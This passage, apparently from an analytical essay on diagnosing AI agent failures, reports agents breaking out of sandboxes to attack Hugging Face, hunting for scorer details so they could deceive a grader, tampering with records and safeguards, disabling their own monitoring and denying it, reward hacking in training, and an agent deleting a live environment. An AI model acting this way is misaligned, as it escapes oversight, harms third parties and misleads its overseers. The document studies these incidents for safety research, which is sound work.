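the two can differ for every policy and still rank all policies in the same order. For example, an agent would behave no differently if its reward counted free space in megabytes instead of gigabytes. The condition that matters to Sienicki and Sienicki is whether at least one of the policies with the highest specified score is unacceptable. Even then, training may not produce that policy, or another safeguard may block it.

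Their condition covers two cases that need different repairs. If some of the top scorers are acceptable, as in ML underspecification, engineers can add a test that selects one of those. If none are, as is typical in specification gaming, they have to change the score or what the system can do.

Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if G_S and G_H differ by at most ε for every available policy, then a policy that maximises G_S is at most 2ε worse than the best policy by human standards. One could argue from this that all these failures are a single problem, which a sufficiently accurate proxy would prevent, but the proxy would have to be accurate for every available policy, which is a strong requirement. In the earlier table of the disk-space agent's returns, the two measures agree exactly for doing nothing and for deleting old logs, but differ by 1,900 for deleting the archive. Engineers who had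 checked only the first two policies would have put ε at 0 and expected no loss, but the actual loss is 600.

"Improve the proxy" is therefore sound but incomplete advice, because the repair depends on the fault. For the file-sorter, it means finding files for which location and dependence disagree. For the clean-up routine, it means writing down a condition about backups. For the rewarded agent, it means making the score correct for behaviour that nobody has seen yet but that training will produce. The objection is stronger when several tests are positive, as with the agent that had all three faults. Arguing over which fault was the real cause would then waste time, since the engineers have to repair all of them anyway.

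### "Specification" in taxonomies of agent failures

The best-known taxonomy of agent failures divides them differently. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven frameworks for teams of language-model agents on more than 200 tasks. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The first was originally about specification and system design, the second covers misalignment between agents, and the third covers checking the finished work.

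*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, reports that the first category accounted for about 42 percent of failures, and describes it as "ambiguous role definitions or absent termination criteria". The category covers more than incomplete instructions, so the 42 percent is not the share of failures they caused. Two of its five members are disobeying the task specification and disobeying the role specification, where the agent violated a written instruction. Engineers can tell a missing stopping rule from a disobeyed one by comparing the failure with what was written, and the two need different repairs. Two other members, repeating steps and losing the conversation history, can occur without any fault in a specification.

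Cemri and colleagues asked a team of agents to program the word game Wordle, and the agents produced a faulty program. A more explicit prompt did not fix the fault, so the wording of the request was not the only problem.

Sources use different names for this category. A later version of MAST calls it "System Design Issues", and *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists the same five failures as "Agent Execution Issues". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still uses "Specification / system design". An engineer with the same transcript might start by rewriting the prompt, reorganising the team of agents or replacing the model, depending on the label.

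MAST has no category for ML underspecification or specification gaming. Its annotators worked from records of what agents did, which don't show how a model trained with another seed would have behaved or what the training rewarded. Gaming a faulty test could count as either disobeying the task or incorrect verification. Task underspecification is just as hard to place, because MAST classes failing to ask for clarification as misalignment between agents, even if the gap was in the user's request. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy with a category called "collusion against the mechanism", which sounds close to gaming. The paper compares its categories with MAST's and finds no counterpart for that one.

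## Agent failures and their competing diagnoses

The engineers who investigated the imaginary disk-space agent could retrain it, check its record against the formula and score its behaviour again. People who investigate real failures usually have only part of that evidence, and some of those who publish a diagnosis have a stake in the conclusion.

### Impossible tasks at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The benchmark gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve hidden data called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Within days, hundreds of agents had broken out and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

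The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

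By their account, the trouble began with impossible tasks. Some of the weaknesses in ExploitGym don't let an attacker reach the flag. The benchmark's makers did not intend this, but estimate that it affects 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a software service that all the agents shared. Others found the request and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

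OpenAI's own figures also point to the impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

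The 198 unsolved tasks aren't necessarily impossible, and they make up only 22 percent of the benchmark, less than its makers' estimate. That estimate may be too high, or models may have found some flags without using the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this because it checked only the flag.

### When nothing acceptable can pass

ML underspecification, incomplete formal specifications and specification gaming all require that something unacceptable can pass the check, so that A ⊄ G. In each of them, something acceptable can usually pass as well. On an impossible task, nothing can do both:

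$$A\cap G=\varnothing.$$

An agent could behave acceptably by stopping and reporting that the task was broken, but it could get the flag only by cheating. Engineers could not fix this by retraining with another seed or adding a property, because no behaviour that passes is acceptable. They have to repair the task or give credit for reporting that it is broken. OpenAI plans to use graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This may help, since GPT-5 cheated far less on ImpossibleBench when it could report a task to a human.

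An impossible task doesn't explain why an agent would attack another company, and most agents with such tasks probably didn't. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the tasks were spread evenly, about 4,400 had one of the unsolved tasks, several times as many as used the message board. Many of the others may have stopped before they found the board, rather than shown restraint, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join it when they did more reasoning.

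### The agents knew the limits

KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, said of the incident that the models "were told to hack" but were not told to break into another company's servers. One could conclude that OpenAI forgot to forbid this, which would be task underspecification.

The transcripts give little support for this. The instructions required agents to use the specified weakness and said they would fail if they got the flag in any other way. The agents also understood limits beyond this rule. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of its task.

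A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Between three and six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did. Some tried to interfere with records and safeguards that might have exposed what they were doing.

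A missing rule therefore explains little, because the agents already knew what it would have told them. However, OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the system prompt and harness of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and says that the system prompts in Codex encourage models to stay within bounds. A written limit may change what an agent does even if it tells the agent nothing new. The experiments changed the prompt and the harness together, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

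### A check that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine how each agent got its flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented this check.

| What an agent could do on an impossible task | The scorer OpenAI used | The scorer the agents imagined |
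|---|---|---|
| Stop and report that the task is impossible | Fail | Fail |
| Submit the calculated flag | Pass | Fail |
| Submit the flag and convince the scorer that it came from the specified weakness | Pass | Pass |

The attack could help only with a scorer the agents had imagined. They were looking for information at Hugging Face about how that scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame" because the agents did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

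This complicates the diagnosis of specification gaming. The scorer in this evaluation did favour cheating over honest work on an impossible task, because it accepted a calculated flag but not an honest report. But attacking Hugging Face scored no higher than submitting a calculated flag, so an engineer who compared only those two scores would find no incentive for the attack. The agents were trying to game a scorer and misjudged what it rewarded.

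Wijk and colleagues studied the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by having AI agents read their transcripts. Each of the 100 agents could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
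| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier picked the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully and consider the two motives hard to separate. They conclude that the attack was mainly about the scorer, whereas OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more.

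The two explanations suggest different precautions. Not storing solutions at the company would make an attack to obtain them less likely, while publishing accurate scoring rules would do the same for an attack to find out how the scorer works. In this case, though, accurate rules would have shown that agents could pass with a flag they hadn't earned. Publishing them might have prevented the attack, but the scores would not have revealed the cheating.

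Gaming explains some of the behaviour less well. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do this unless it thought it had nothing to lose. Many thought this because they had already seen a calculated flag and believed the imagined scorer would disqualify them. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. But agents also wrote about altruism and fairness, and OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether.

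### What training had rewarded

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its evidence for reward hacking comes from both training and the attack.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original into its submission and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no function for this. It gained extra access to the computer, used it to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run. That run contributed to the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack.

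These examples are much closer to ordinary specification gaming than the attack is. Training rewarded the exploit and so reinforced it, and the model may then have carried the habit into an evaluation where it earned no reward. Khalifa and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when a model that had learned to tamper with arithmetic tests later cheated at ordinary programming.

The unauthorised communication may have a different origin. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and believes the agents generalised from this to improvised channels. If the feedback on official teamwork was correct, this looks like goal misgeneralization. A model could learn to cooperate with any agent it finds, when its developers wanted it to cooperate only with agents on the same task. But OpenAI also says training reinforced some of the improvised communication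 once it appeared, so a faulty reward may have strengthened a habit that correct feedback started.

Broken tasks appeared in training as well. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it could not reach them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way around the restriction and incidentally left a file in the shared service that later agents used as a message board. Four days later, an agent missing a different file deliberately left a note there asking for it.

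The adopted goals are harder to classify. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as the authorisation it needed. The first agent had just described its task correctly and completely, but it was wrong about who could change the task. OpenAI plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

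*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. It also objects that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter account quotes some, but only in selected fragments, so readers cannot judge how many agents cared about the scorer, the solutions or the group.

I think the prosaic explanation fits the start of the incident well: an agent with an impossible task and a history of rewarded shortcuts looked for another shortcut. It fits the later stages less well, when agents were giving up their own chances in order to help others with unrelated tasks.

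### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General rejects the "rogue" AI explanation and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He blames OpenAI for testing models in a flawed environment without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous, and attributes this to a culture that put growth and speed before safety.

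OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company responded to the lawsuit by saying that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI's own timeline supports part of the complaint. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service in this way, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken over the service with administrator rights. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed the evaluations two days later. It now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

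This is good evidence that OpenAI could have expected another breakout, though perhaps not one of this size or against this target. A combination of events can be rare even when people were warned of each part. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined weaknesses that nobody had known about. In formal methods terms, the evaluation relied on an assumption about its environment, that the sandbox would hold, and the events of early July had already cast doubt on that assumption.

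The complaint therefore conflicts less with the diagnosis of gaming than it seems to. The state has to establish what OpenAI knew and what it should have done. An engineer who wants to prevent another incident also has to find out why the agents looked for a way out. Even if the cause was a faulty reward, OpenAI would be no less responsible, because it chose the reward.

A successful safeguard does not reveal the cause of a failure either. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It would have sent the same alert whether the agents had learned to cheat from a faulty reward, a misleading set of training tasks or an unlucky seed.

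### A deleted environment at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to one of its systems in December 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment.

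Amazon blamed user error. It said the interruption affected a single service in one region of mainland China, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that any other developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It also said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

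Amazon's explanation concerns the access policy, a written rule that a computer enforces. If the policy allowed a deletion that Amazon would have wanted it to block, the policy was incomplete in the same way as the formula that let the disk-space agent delete backups. The repair Amazon describes fits this diagnosis and would protect the service from a careless engineer as well as an agent.

But the permission only made the deletion possible. An engineer with the same permission might have made a smaller change, so Amazon's comparison with other tools doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the whole environment. The newspaper's account focuses more on that choice.

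The instruction could have led to the choice. If the engineer asked the agent to fix a fault and expected a small repair, the task was underspecified, because the request left open how much the agent could delete. If the engineer asked for a fresh environment, the agent did what it was told. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper published the wording of the instruction.

The deletion could also have come from the agent's judgment. Agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when the stakes were high as when they were low, so Kiro may have given too little weight to the risk. To test this, Amazon could give Kiro the same request and permissions many times in a copy of the system, then do the same with experienced engineers. If Kiro often deleted the environment and the engineers rarely did, the permissions alone would not explain the deletion. Amazon would then have to look at how it had trained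 or instructed the agent.

The published evidence best supports the incomplete access policy as the fault, and Amazon was right to repair it first. Either of the other two explanations could also be true.

### Routine instructions taken as permission

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then denied doing so. Both cases occurred during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rank them among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

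The first half of this looks like task underspecification. People who give a routine instruction seldom add that the agent must leave the monitoring alone, just as the instruction to free up disk space did not mention backups. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes whatever stops it from finishing a task.

The denial is harder to explain this way. An agent that sincerely believed it had permission would have no obvious reason to deny what it did, although it might have lost track of its earlier actions. If training had rewarded reports that made the work look clean, the denial could instead be specification gaming. The term "over-persistence" describes the behaviour without identifying its cause. A faulty reward could make an agent too persistent, and so could training tasks in which removing an obstacle was always right.

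OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, and Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also describes the cause as unknown. Saying so is more useful than confidently naming a cause, because a company that settled on task underspecification would add a sentence about monitoring to its instructions and might stop looking for a reward that taught the agent to misreport its work.

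### How labels shape the counts

Single incidents cannot show which failures are common, so researchers also collect large numbers of reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's public collection, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user-reported incidents. The most frequent label is overeagerness, at 43.4 percent, and reward hacking accounts for 6.0 percent.

| Label | Share | Reports |
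|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |

The published reports come from LessWrong, the technology forum Hacker News and GitHub, where programmers report faults in software. A language model assigned the labels, and the published set contains only reports for which the model's confidence was at least 0.9. Nobody verified the incidents. One report can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

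The 6 percent figure may understate the share of agent failures that are specification gaming, because reports labeled metric spoofing or test tampering are usually cases of gaming too. If none of those reports also have the reward-hacking label, the total rises to 349 reports, or 9.7 percent.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the project's own write-up on LessWrong, describes the whole collection as examples of reward hacking and says that overeagerness "falls within the reward-hacking family". It argues that training rewarded models more for finishing a task than for respecting safeguards, so they learned to override the safeguards. Counting overeagerness as reward hacking raises the share of reward hacking from 6 percent to at least 43.4 percent, and to 49.4 percent if no report carries both labels.

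The write-up's explanation of overeagerness is plausible, and OpenAI's training examples show that a reward can have this effect. But a user's report, like the records behind MAST, rarely contains the evidence to test that explanation. The user can describe what an agent deleted and perhaps quote the request, but doesn't know what the training rewarded. In *AM-Bench*, agents nearly always broke constraints that the instruction omitted, and users would probably call some of that overeager. Behaviour that users call overeager could come from a vague instruction, a faulty reward, misleading training data or chance.

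The collection probably also misses gaming that succeeds. A user soon notices a missing directory, but a program that passes its tests because the agent cheated looks like finished work. Reward hacking may therefore make up a smaller share of reports than of failures, but the difference can't be estimated from the reports alone.

Other counts use different definitions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions 44 incidents METR had documented across major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither count is a rate, because neither comes with the number of runs in which something similar could have gone wrong. They also measure different things, since an agent deliberately acting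 against its user's intentions is not the same as a developer losing control of it.

### What outside investigators could not examine

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called for AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It wants investigators to establish what motivated the agents and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and to judge whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The investigation at OpenAI, which began on July 29, met only some of METR's conditions.

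| What METR wants investigators to have | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which drove about 5 percent of the agents, but not to the main model |
| Transcripts of the incident | About 1,300, covering a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
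| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found no case in which it lied to them, but could not rule this out. They did find errors and a tendency to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

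Despite these limits, the evidence establishes fairly well what the agents did and what they expected the scorer to reward, but not how they came to behave this way. OpenAI redacted some information about how it trained and used the main model, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Outsiders can therefore rely only on OpenAI's account of what the training rewarded.

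Even OpenAI's evidence about training is incomplete. It shows that probing became more common over one training run and that some of it earned a reward, but something else in the run could have contributed to the increase. METR's proposed experiments would help. If OpenAI trained a copy of the model without the tasks that had rewarded exploits, and the copy did not attack Hugging Face in a simulation of the same evaluation, the case for specification gaming would be much stronger. If the copy still joined the attack, the multi-agent training or some other part of the pipeline would be a more likely cause.

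No published account includes a test of ML underspecification either. Two models took part, but they came from different training procedures. Their shares of 95 and 5 percent do not show which was more prone to join, because OpenAI did not publish how many agents it launched with each. OpenAI would have to repeat the training with other seeds to find out whether chance played a part. The company told Wijk and colleagues that even its researchers no longer have access to the original model.
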